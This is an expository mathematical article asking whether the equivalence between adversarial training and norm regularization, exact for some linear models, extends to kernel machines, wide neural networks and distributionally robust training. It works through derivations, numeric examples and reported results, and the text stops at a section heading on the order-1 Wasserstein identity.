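# Does the equivalence of robustness and regularization hold beyond linear models?

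## The linear equivalence and what it would mean to extend it

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do little damage to its predictions. Regularization, an older technique, trains the model on ordinary data but adds a penalty to the training objective that usually grows with the size of the model's weights. For linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results, the two are closely related, and under some conditions they are the same optimization problem written in two ways. Such an identity would be useful for neural networks because a penalty might replace the computationally intensive search for harmful inputs that adversarial training requires. Whether a similar identity exists for neural networks depends on exactly what holds in the linear case, which is less than the slogan "robustness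 equals regularization" suggests.

### Two optimization problems

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction is. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its now usual form, a minimization with a maximization inside it:

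$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss on this example the most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that change. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, measured in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate (for an image, any pixel value), the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Importantly, the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each example separately.

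Regularization solves a different problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \lambda R(\theta),$$

where $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Ridge regression takes the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the weights as $R$. The Lasso takes the $\ell_1$ norm, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Neither involves a search for a worst case.

For a neural network no simple formula gives the inner maximum, so training relies on approximate search. The search follows the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ (not with respect to the parameters). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along its sign, the "fast gradient sign method". Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and after each one projects the result back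 into the allowed ball:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The loss PGD finds is only a lower bound on the true inner maximum, so a network can look more robust than it is.

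*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how often this happens. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of its loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. The apparent robustness that results is called gradient masking. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant changes none of its decisions, yet on one published model this alone made the attack far more effective. To address the problem, the paper introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and two attacks of different design, one of which uses only the model's outputs. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that the model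 still classifies correctly under attack) than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

### The linear case

A linear model needs none of this machinery. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let the model predict the sign of $w\cdot x$. (A constant term may be added to the score; the perturbation does not touch it.) The margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger when it is more confident. After a perturbation the margin is

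$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x + y\,w\cdot\delta.$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$. Its smallest value over the allowed ball is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u$$

is the dual norm, the largest change that a linear function with weights $w$ can undergo per unit of perturbation. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary the worst move shifts every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. Coordinate $j$ then costs $\varepsilon|w_j|$ of margin and the total cost is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so $\ell_1$ is dual to $\ell_\infty$. Against an $\ell_2$ adversary the worst move runs straight along $w$ and costs $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

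Now take any loss $\phi$ that depends on the margin alone and never rises as the margin grows. The worst loss occurs at the smallest margin, and therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = \phi\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The identity removes the inner maximization without approximation. It is still used today. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) starts its analysis of gradient descent from the $\ell_\infty$ version for logistic regression.

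The dual norm is also the Lipschitz constant of the linear score, the largest ratio of output change to input change over the whole domain. For classifiers, this constant alone does not determine robustness. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) points out that multiplying a model's output by ten multiplies its Lipschitz constant by ten but changes neither its predictions nor which attacks succeed.

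### The norm sits inside the loss

The formula just derived subtracts a norm of the weights from the margin before applying the loss function, rather than adding it to the loss as a penalty. How much the norm increases the loss depends on the original margin.

Logistic regression, whose loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ at margin $m$, shows the effect. Suppose the attack reduces the margin by 0.7. The loss rises by almost the full 0.7 for a badly misclassified point with $m=-5$, by about 0.11 at $m=2$, and by less than 0.0001 at $m=10$. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that the effective penalty fades once the model classifies a point confidently, whereas an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights stays the same however good the fit. They regarded the weight penalty as more pessimistic, and reported that a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a network for handwritten digits was already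 too large (training stuck at over 5% error), although adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.25$ worked well.

Galloway and colleagues disputed some of this. The formula printed in 2014 had the label in the wrong place, so the norm term penalized one class and favoured the other; they corrected it to the form above. They also objected that the penalty fades only for confident *correct* predictions, which a linear model can reach only if $\varepsilon$ is small relative to the distance between the classes. In their runs on the digits 3 and 7 with $\varepsilon=0.25$, training spent much of its time where the logistic loss is nearly linear, and there the norm term acts as if it had been added outside the loss. They discounted the comparison with the coefficient of 0.0025 as a single trial on a network of unreported design. The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange implies.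 Goodfellow and colleagues had already written that the penalty is not guaranteed to fade and that adversarial training worsens underfitting when the model fits poorly. Both sides accept the algebra but differ over which regime occurs in actual training.

Galloway and colleagues also described the $\ell_2$ case geometrically. If $d(x)$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the attacked margin equals $\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)$. Adversarial training therefore shifts every point by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side of the boundary, while a weight penalty shrinks $\|w\|_2$, which rescales the loss without moving the points.

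### A worked example

For $w=(3,-4)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dual norm of $w$ is $|3|+|-4|=7$, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.7. The loss is the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$ used in support vector machines, which is zero for margins above 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1.

| Point | Label | Margin | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Clean loss plus 0.7 |
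|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (0, 0.05) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The adversarial training objective is 2.7, while replacing the attack with a penalty of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ per point gives 3.4. The entire difference comes from the point $(2,1)$. The attack lowers its margin from 2 to 1.3, which is still above 1, so the attack adds nothing to the objective there, while the penalty adds the full 0.7.

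Suppose instead that the adversary has a single budget of 0.1 to divide among the three points. It can raise the total loss by at most 0.7, for example by using the whole budget on either of the two points with margins below 1. The worst-case total loss is therefore 2.0, exactly the clean loss of 1.3 plus 0.1 times the norm.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) turned this observation into a theorem in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. If the norms of the perturbations to all the training points sum to at most $c$, and no linear classifier separates the two classes, then the worst-case total hinge loss equals the total on the unperturbed data plus $c\|w\|_*$, for every $w$ and every constant term. The proof uses non-separability to guarantee that every candidate classifier misclassifies at least one point. The hinge loss is linear in the margin there, so an adversary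 that perturbs only that point, by norm $c$, can increase the total loss by exactly $c\|w\|_*$. No allowed perturbation can increase it more, because the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls.

The three points in the table are separable, so the equality above holds at that $w$ but not in general. At $10w=(30,-40)$, the margins are 20, 5 and 2, and the clean loss is zero. The best attack lowers the margin of 2 to $-5$, giving a loss of 6, but the penalty formula gives 7. Adding a fourth point at $(0,0.05)$ with the contrary label $+1$ makes the data inseparable and restores the equality. At $10w$ the clean loss is then 3 and the worst-case loss is 10, which equals the clean loss plus the penalty of 7.

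This theorem assumes that the adversary has one budget shared across the whole sample, so it does not turn standard adversarial training, which gives each point its own budget, into a norm penalty. People have nonetheless read it as a statement about standard adversarial training. Ginodi's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), states the shared budget correctly in the body, but its abstract describes an adversary that may move each point within a ball of fixed radius. In the example, that is the difference between 2.0 and 2.7. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because separate budgets allow the worst case to occur at every point at once, which they considered too conservative. Their result explains why support vector machines tolerate a limited total amount of disturbance.

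### Linear regression is not always equivalent either

*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) works out when the two problems coincide for regression, where the model predicts a number. The inputs form a matrix with one row per example, and the adversary adds a matrix $\Delta$ from an "uncertainty set". The problems are equivalent, in the paper's sense, if the worst-case loss equals the clean loss plus a penalty, whatever the weights and the residuals (the errors of the unperturbed predictions) are.

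For linear models, the equivalence holds if the set of allowed perturbations suits the loss. For example, if the loss is the square root of the sum of squared errors, and the adversary may change each feature (a column of the data matrix) by a vector of $\ell_2$ length at most $\lambda$, then the worst-case loss is the loss on the unperturbed data plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$. This is essentially the Lasso. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a version with a separate bound for each feature, which produces a weighted $\ell_1$ penalty.

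Adversarial training, however, bounds the change to each *example*, a row. An attack can increase the absolute error on every example by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If the loss is the sum of absolute errors over $n$ examples, the worst case is exactly the clean loss plus a penalty of $n\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The penalty is also exact if the loss is the single largest error. Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed that no other loss in the $\ell_p$ family has this property. For example, suppose two residuals are 0 and 5, and the attack can increase each by 0.7. The root of the summed squares rises from 5 to about 5.74, but the smallest penalty that depends only on the weights and covers every case would put it at 5.99. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the guaranteed upper and lower penalties differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the gap can widen as the number of examples grows. The robust and penalized problems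 may also have no solution in common, whatever the strength of the penalty.

The ordinary squared error is a case in point. Half the squared error under attack is $\tfrac12(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$ for a residual $r$ and an $\ell_2$ adversary, and multiplying out leaves a cross term $\varepsilon\|w\|_2|r|$. For Gaussian data *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) writes the average as

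$$\mathcal R + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{2\mathcal R} + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

with $\mathcal R$ the clean risk. The last term is a ridge penalty, but the middle one mixes the size of the weights with the quality of the fit.

### What the linear case relies on

The exact results draw on three features of linear models. The gradient of the score is $w$ at every input, so the most harmful direction is the same before and after the move, and the same for all examples up to the sign of the label. The inner maximization has a closed form. And the loss of margin, $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, depends on the weights alone and not on where the data lie. (The resulting rise in the *loss* may still depend on the data, as the hinge and squared-error examples show.)

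Unlike with a linear score, the largest increase a perturbation can cause in a nonlinear score can depend on the input, and the gradient at that input may not predict it exactly. Suppose the score is $x^2$ in one dimension, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. At $x=1$ the gradient predicts a largest increase of 0.2, but the true value is 0.21. At $x=0$ the gradient predicts no change, but the score can increase by 0.01.

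### Four grades of equivalence

People use "equivalence" for claims of quite different strength, and someone who calls the adversarial training of deep networks "just regularization" might mean any of them.

The strongest standard is *equal objectives for every parameter value*. Regression with absolute errors meets this standard, and so does the shared-budget theorem on inseparable data. The robust and regularized problems then have the same solutions, and gradient descent takes the same path towards them.

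With *equal minimizers*, the two objectives differ but the same weights minimize both, perhaps after retuning $\lambda$. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a model has more parameters than data points, adversarial training below a threshold radius selects the smallest-norm weights that fit the data perfectly. For a single data point, the worst-case error is $|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and each unit of dual norm can reduce the first term by up to $\|x\|$ while adding $\varepsilon$ to the second. As long as $\varepsilon<\|x\|$, the error is therefore smallest when the weights fit the point exactly and their norm is no larger than that requires. Ridge regression and the Lasso, by contrast, approach such a solution only as their penalty goes to zero, as *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*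 (2022) notes. We can infer little from equal minimizers about a model whose training stops before it reaches the minimum.

*Equality in the limit of small $\varepsilon$* is an approximation. For logistic loss, the attack adds roughly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At a margin of 2 with $\|w\|_*=7$, this formula gives an increase of 0.0083 for $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the true increase is 0.0086. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gives 0.083, and the true increase is 0.114. How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on the curvature of the loss, so for a network it has to be measured.

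The weakest is *a one-sided bound*. The penalized objective is never below the worst-case loss (3.4 and 2.7 in the table), so making the objective small guarantees that the worst-case loss is small too. But the weights that minimize the bound may not minimize the worst-case loss, and if the bound is loose, their worst-case loss may be far from the minimum. For kernel machines, which are linear models applied to transformed inputs, the penalized objective exactly equals the worst-case loss when the adversary perturbs the transformed data, under the same conditions as before, but is only a bound when the adversary perturbs the raw input.

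## Kernel machines: exact in feature space, a bound in input space

A kernel machine transforms its inputs into features. Its predictions can be nonlinear in the input, but the model is still linear in its weights. The exact formula from linear regression therefore applies to an adversary who changes the features, but a real attacker can only change the input.

### Kernels, feature maps and function norms

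A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. Every kernel has a feature map $\Phi$, a transformation of the input such that $k(x,x')=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$. For example, when $x$ is a single number, the kernel $(1+xx')^2$ has three features, $\Phi(x)=(1,\sqrt2\,x,\,x^2)$, as multiplying out confirms. The model predicts

$$f(x)=w\cdot\Phi(x)=w_0+\sqrt2\,w_1x+w_2x^2.$$

Predictions are linear in $w$ but not in $x$. The function norm $\|f\|$ is the Euclidean length of $w$, or of the shortest such $w$ if several give the same function. For example, the function $x^2$ has $w=(0,0,1)$, so its norm is 1.

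Many popular kernels have infinitely many features. One is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2)$, where a larger $\gamma$ makes similarity fall off faster with distance. Training such a model is possible because of a result known as the representer theorem. If the objective is a loss at the training points plus a penalty that grows with $\|f\|$, the best function has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),$$

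with one coefficient per training point. The reason is simple: any part of $w$ orthogonal to all the training features would lengthen $w$ without changing a single training prediction. The norm follows from the kernel too, as $\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. Kernel ridge regression, the standard method for predicting numbers, minimizes the average squared error plus $\lambda\|f\|^2$.

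### The exact result

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary add a vector $d$ to $\Phi(x)$ instead of changing $x$. The length of $d$ is at most $\delta$, which here denotes a radius in feature space ($\varepsilon$ remains the radius in input space). The prediction changes by $w\cdot d$, which can take any value between $-\delta\|f\|$ and $\delta\|f\|$, and the worst choice pushes the prediction further from the correct answer $y$:

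$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\big(y-w\cdot(\Phi(x)+d)\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2.$$

The formula holds for every function, data point and radius. It matches the one for linear regression under an $\ell_2$ attack, with $\Phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Like the linear formula, it has a cross term, here $2\delta\|f\|\,|y-f(x)|$, so the objective differs from that of kernel ridge regression.

For classification, Xu and colleagues had already extended their shared-budget theorem to kernels. The penalty is $\|f\|$, and the theorem requires that no linear classifier separate the two classes in feature space. Kernel support vector machines usually penalize the squared norm, which gives the same solutions after retuning the coefficient. The non-separability condition is harder to meet than in the linear case. With a Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable unless two identical inputs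 have different labels, so the penalized objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even against an adversary who perturbs the data in feature space.

### Solving it by repeated ridge regression

Although the regression objective is not a ridge regression, a sequence of ridge regressions can minimize it. The method uses the fact that, for positive $a$ and $b$, the square $(a+b)^2$ is the smallest value of

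$$\frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}$$

over $\eta$ between 0 and 1, with the minimum at $\eta=a/(a+b)$. Taking $a$ as the absolute residual $|r_i|=|y_i-f(x_i)|$ and $b$ as $\delta\|f\|$ separates the residual from the norm. With every $\eta_i$ held fixed, the problem is a kernel ridge regression in which example $i$ has weight $v_i=1/\eta_i$. The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues solves that regression, updates the weights and the penalty, and repeats. Written out, the updates are

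$$v_i=1+\frac{\delta\|f\|}{|r_i|},\qquad \lambda=\delta^2+\delta\,\frac{\text{mean }|r_i|}{\|f\|}.$$

If $\|f\|=2$, $\delta=0.1$ and the two residuals are 0.1 and 1, the weights are 3 and 1.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.0375. The weighted ridge objective is then 0.765, which is also the average of the worst-case squared errors $0.3^2$ and $1.2^2$. Examples that the model fits well get more weight than in ordinary ridge regression. An example with zero residual would get infinite weight, so the implementation adds a small constant. Each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary kernel ridge regression, and a few rounds are usually enough.

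The update for $\lambda$ also suggests why $\delta$ can be set without knowing how noisy the data are. If the data come from a true function of norm $R$ plus noise of size $\sigma$, the recommended $\lambda$ in ridge regression theory is proportional to $\sigma/R$, which the user does not know. The update replaces $\sigma$ with the mean residual and $R$ with $\|f\|$, so the algorithm estimates this ratio as it runs.

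Ribeiro and colleagues prove bounds on the error at the training inputs that fit this account. For Gaussian noise and a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, the error of adversarial training with $\delta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is at most of order $\sigma R/\sqrt n$, ignoring terms that shrink faster. Ridge regression has a bound of the same order if $\lambda$ is tuned to $\sigma/R$. If $\lambda$ is only set proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound has $\sigma^2+R^2$ in place of $\sigma R$, which for $\sigma=0.1$ and $R=1$ is 1.01 instead of 0.1. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that untuned ridge regression does worse. But in experiments on several regression datasets, adversarial training with a default $\delta$ did at least as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated $\lambda$.

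Adversarial training does act as a convenient regularizer here, but its perturbation radius shrinks as the dataset grows, unlike an attacker's.

### Most feature perturbations correspond to no input

Changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ moves the features a distance of $\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|$. If the feature radius is at least this large for every allowed change of input, an adversary who perturbs the features directly can reproduce the effect of any allowed input change. The worst-case loss in feature space is then at least the worst-case loss in input space.

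The feature adversary can also make moves that no change of input produces. In the three-feature example, the feature vectors of inputs form a curve in three-dimensional space. At $x=0$ the feature vector is $(1,0,0)$. To raise $f(x)=x^2$ as much as possible, the feature adversary moves to $(1,0,\delta)$, but no input has those features, because it would have to be zero and have a square of $\delta$. A real attacker with input radius 0.1 can reach $(1,\,0.141,\,0.01)$, a feature distance of 0.142, and raise $f$ by 0.01. The feature adversary with the same feature radius raises it by 0.142.

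For the Gaussian kernel, the feature radius that matches a given input radius can be worked out exactly. Since $k(x,x)=1$,

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2=2-2k(x,x')=2-2e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}.$$

This is at most $\delta^2$ when

$$\|x-x'\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}}.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues' table of radii has $2-\delta$ where this formula has $2-\delta^2$, because their appendix treats the squared distance as the distance. For $\delta<1$, the printed version overstates the protection. At $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.415$, it gives an input radius of 0.48 instead of the correct 0.30.

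The bound can be very loose. Take $\gamma=1$ and the function $f(x)=k(x,0)=e^{-x^2}$. An attacker who starts at $x=0$ with input radius 0.3 can lower $f$ from 1 to 0.914, a change of 0.086. The matching feature radius is 0.415. Because $f$ has norm 1, this is also the feature-space bound on the change, and it is almost five times the actual change. If the correct answer is 1, the worst-case squared error is 0.0074 and the bound on it is 0.172.

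Shrinking the radius makes the bound looser relative to the true change. At an input radius of 0.03, the true change is 0.0009 and the bound is 0.042, about 47 times as large. Near the top of the curve, the true change falls with the square of the radius, while the bound falls only in proportion to the radius. So the feature-space formula does not become exact for small attacks. It can be exact for particular functions. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, for example, the function $k(\cdot,x')-k(\cdot,x)$ changes between them by exactly its norm times the feature distance. But a trained model would need this property at every training point for the two objectives to agree.

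Xu and colleagues claim in an appendix to their paper that the two worst cases are equal for kernels that depend only on distance, such as the Gaussian. The example refutes this. Their proof assumes that the features of actual inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in feature space, but only weighted sums of those features do.

The bound also depends on the kernel being smooth. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change of input then moves the features by $\sqrt2$. A feature radius below $\sqrt2$ therefore covers no change of input, and the trained classifier gives the same answer for every input outside the training set.

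Although the bound is loose, feature-space training can help against input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, and measured $R^2$, the share of variance the model explains (negative if the model does worse than always predicting the mean). Without an attack, $R^2$ was 0.57 for cross-validated ridge regression and 0.56 for training with a feature radius of 0.01. Under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1, it fell to 0.26 for ridge regression and 0.40 for feature-space training. A feature radius of 0.1 gave the best result under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1 (0.30, compared with −0.16 for ridge regression) but lowered $R^2$ without an attack to 0.38.

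Models trained directly on $\ell_\infty$ input attacks scored only −0.11 under that same attack, which is surprising because their training should have given them an advantage. The paper's text gives their training radius as 0.05 and its results table gives 0.1, but either way they barely improved on ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. This seems plausible because the inner maximization over inputs has no closed form, and approximate search may have solved it poorly. The comparison is evidence that an easily optimized bound can be more useful than an exact objective that is hard to optimize, but not that the two objectives are close.

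### What training against input perturbations requires

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the input-space problem for classifiers. The first difficulty is that the representer theorem, which usually guarantees a finite formula for the solution, relies on knowing the points at which the loss evaluates $f$. Under attack, those points depend on $f$, so the formula is no longer guaranteed.

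Their remedy is to replace the worst-case loss with its first-order approximation for small $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i \ell_i(f(x_i))+\varepsilon\,\big\|\ell_i'(f(x_i))\,\nabla f(x_i)\big\|_*+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2.$$

The middle term is a gradient-norm penalty, and the dual norm appears for the same reason as in the linear case. This objective depends only on the values and slopes of $f$ at the training points. Slopes, like values, are linear in $w$, so the argument behind the representer theorem works again, with more terms:

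$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+\beta_i\cdot\nabla_{z}k(x,z)\big|_{z=x_i}.$$

Each training point now contributes a kernel and its derivative with respect to each input coordinate. For 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images, this means 785 coefficients per training point instead of one.

The objective is also non-convex, because the penalty multiplies the slope of the loss by the slope of $f$, and both depend on $f$. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, so Yadav and colleagues replace it with 1 to get the convex penalty $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_*$. This penalty no longer accounts for the smaller effect of an attack at confidently classified points, where the slope of the loss is small. At a margin of 2 that slope is 0.12 in size, so the convex penalty is more than eight times the first-order effect. With more than two classes, their memory-saving version restricts the form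 of the coefficients, which makes the problem non-convex again.

The function $e^{-x^2}$ shows how the gradient estimate compares with the feature-space bound. The input radius is again 0.3.

| Starting point | Largest true change in $f$ | Gradient estimate | Feature-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.415 |
| 0.5 | 0.252 | 0.234 | 0.415 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.415 |

On the slopes of the curve, the gradient estimate is much closer to the true worst-case change than the feature-space bound is, but it can be too low. At the top of the curve it is zero, even though an attack still changes the output. The feature-space bound is never too low, and it doesn't depend on where the point lies. For a linear function, all three columns would show the same number.

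The penalty did not save computation in the experiments either. On an RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, ordinary kernel logistic regression on ten-class FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) took about 30 seconds, and the penalized version took about 24 hours. Adversarial training of a small convolutional network took about 12 minutes.

### How robust kernel machines are in practice

Most of the study concerns kernel machines with no adversarial training. Yadav and colleagues trained kernel ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels (the Laplacian kernel decays with distance rather than squared distance). They compared these with fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet and the much larger WideResNet, also without adversarial training. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the best clean validation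 accuracy and then attacked the trained model. The table shows accuracy in percent under $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks. KMNIST contains cursive Japanese characters, and QMNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | $\varepsilon=12/255$ | $\varepsilon=20/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Laplacian kernel ridge | 90.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| | LeNet | 90.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| | WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
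| KMNIST | Laplacian kernel ridge | 92.6 | 82.5 | 69.5 |
| | LeNet | 95.5 | 80.2 | 57.6 |
| | WideResNet | 98.6 | 84.2 | 30.7 |
| QMNIST | Laplacian kernel ridge | 98.2 | 95.1 | 89.6 |
| | LeNet | 98.9 | 93.4 | 79.7 |
| | WideResNet | 99.5 | 96.7 | 75.9 |

The advantage is large on FashionMNIST. On the other two datasets it appears mainly at the larger radius, and WideResNet is ahead at 12/255. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4% in four of five two-class tasks, but LeNet was more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

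The comparison with adversarially trained networks needs more care because the networks were tested against larger perturbations than they were trained on. On KMNIST at $\varepsilon=40/255$, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while adversarially trained LeNet and fully connected networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. But those networks had trained against perturbations of at most 16/255, and adversarial training offers no guarantee beyond the radius used in training. Across the study, the ten-class networks were trained at 8/255, 16/255 or 24/255, depending on the dataset, and tested at up to 55/255. The results show that the kernel machine's accuracy declines more slowly as attacks grow, but they are weaker evidence of which model is better against the attacks that the networks trained for.

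Weak attacks could also make the kernel machines look more robust than they are. Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and it did less damage than PGD to the models above. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the attack used only 16 or 32 random directions per step on images with hundreds of pixels. They did find masking in one related model, a classifier built from random approximations to the Laplacian kernel's features.

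Little of the robustness in these experiments appears to come from the norm penalty, even though the feature-space formula ties robustness to $\|f\|$. The ridge parameter $\lambda$ had little effect on robust accuracy except at much larger values, where robustness improved and clean accuracy fell. One possible reason is that a weak penalty barely changes the fitted function or its norm. The choice of kernel mattered more, with less smooth kernels and shorter length scales (larger $\gamma$, for the Gaussian kernel) giving more robust classifiers. The loss mattered too. On KMNIST at 40/255, ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 12.5% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for logistic regression, although the two models may also have had different length scales.

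### Wide and deep networks as kernel machines

Some neural networks are themselves close to kernel machines. If a network's layers are extremely wide and its initial parameters $\theta_0$ are suitably scaled, each parameter moves so little during training that

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In the limit of infinite width, a neural network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the initial network with respect to its parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the corresponding kernel the neural tangent kernel. The exact formula holds for an adversary who perturbs these derivatives, with the distance $\|\theta-\theta_0\|$ replacing the function norm. The derivatives are nonlinear in $x$, so the formula is again only a bound for an adversary who perturbs the input. Ribeiro and colleagues propose this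 extension to neural networks as future work.

Networks of ordinary width also change their features during training, which a kernel machine with a fixed kernel cannot do. Yadav and colleagues tested the recursive feature machine, which repeatedly adjusts its kernel to emphasize the input directions in which its predictions change most. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, this raised the clean accuracy of one Gaussian kernel machine from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$ from 34.4% to 21.3%. If learned features have the same effect in networks, results for fixed kernels will overstate networks' robustness.

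*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2018) treats a practical deep network $f$ as a member, at least approximately, of a space of functions defined by a kernel whose feature map never increases distances. An input change of length at most 1 can then change the output by at most $\|f\|$, the norm of $f$ in that space. Nobody can compute this norm for a real network, but the largest output change that an attack finds within this limit is a lower bound on it, and so is the size of the gradient of $f$ at any input. The paper uses such lower bounds as penalties and obtains upper estimates from the layers' weight matrices. In this scheme, searching for a worst-case input is a way to estimate the regularizer, so the norm penalty does not remove the need for the search. Reducing a lower bound also does not guarantee that the norm is small.

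## Adversaries that shift the data distribution: when the penalty is a Lipschitz constant

The adversary in Xu and colleagues' theorem has one budget for the whole training set and moves each training point as a unit. A stronger adversary could also split a point, moving part of its weight and leaving the rest in place. This adversary chooses a new data distribution, and training against it is called distributionally robust optimization. Even for some nonlinear models, the exact penalty for this adversary is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

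### Wasserstein distance

The training set can be treated as probability mass, with $1/n$ at each of its $n$ points. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two distributions is the minimum average distance that mass must travel to turn one into the other. Moving all the mass by 0.2 in the same direction gives a distance of 0.2, as does moving 5% of it by 4 and leaving the rest in place.

Higher orders give more weight to long moves. The order-$p$ distance is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance moved, so moving 5% of the mass by 4 gives an order-2 distance of about 0.89. The order-$\infty$ distance is the longest distance that any of the mass moves, which is 4 in this example.

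The robust problem is to minimize the worst average loss over all distributions $Q$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the training data $P_n$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Unless stated otherwise, the adversary can change inputs but not labels.

### The identity for order 1

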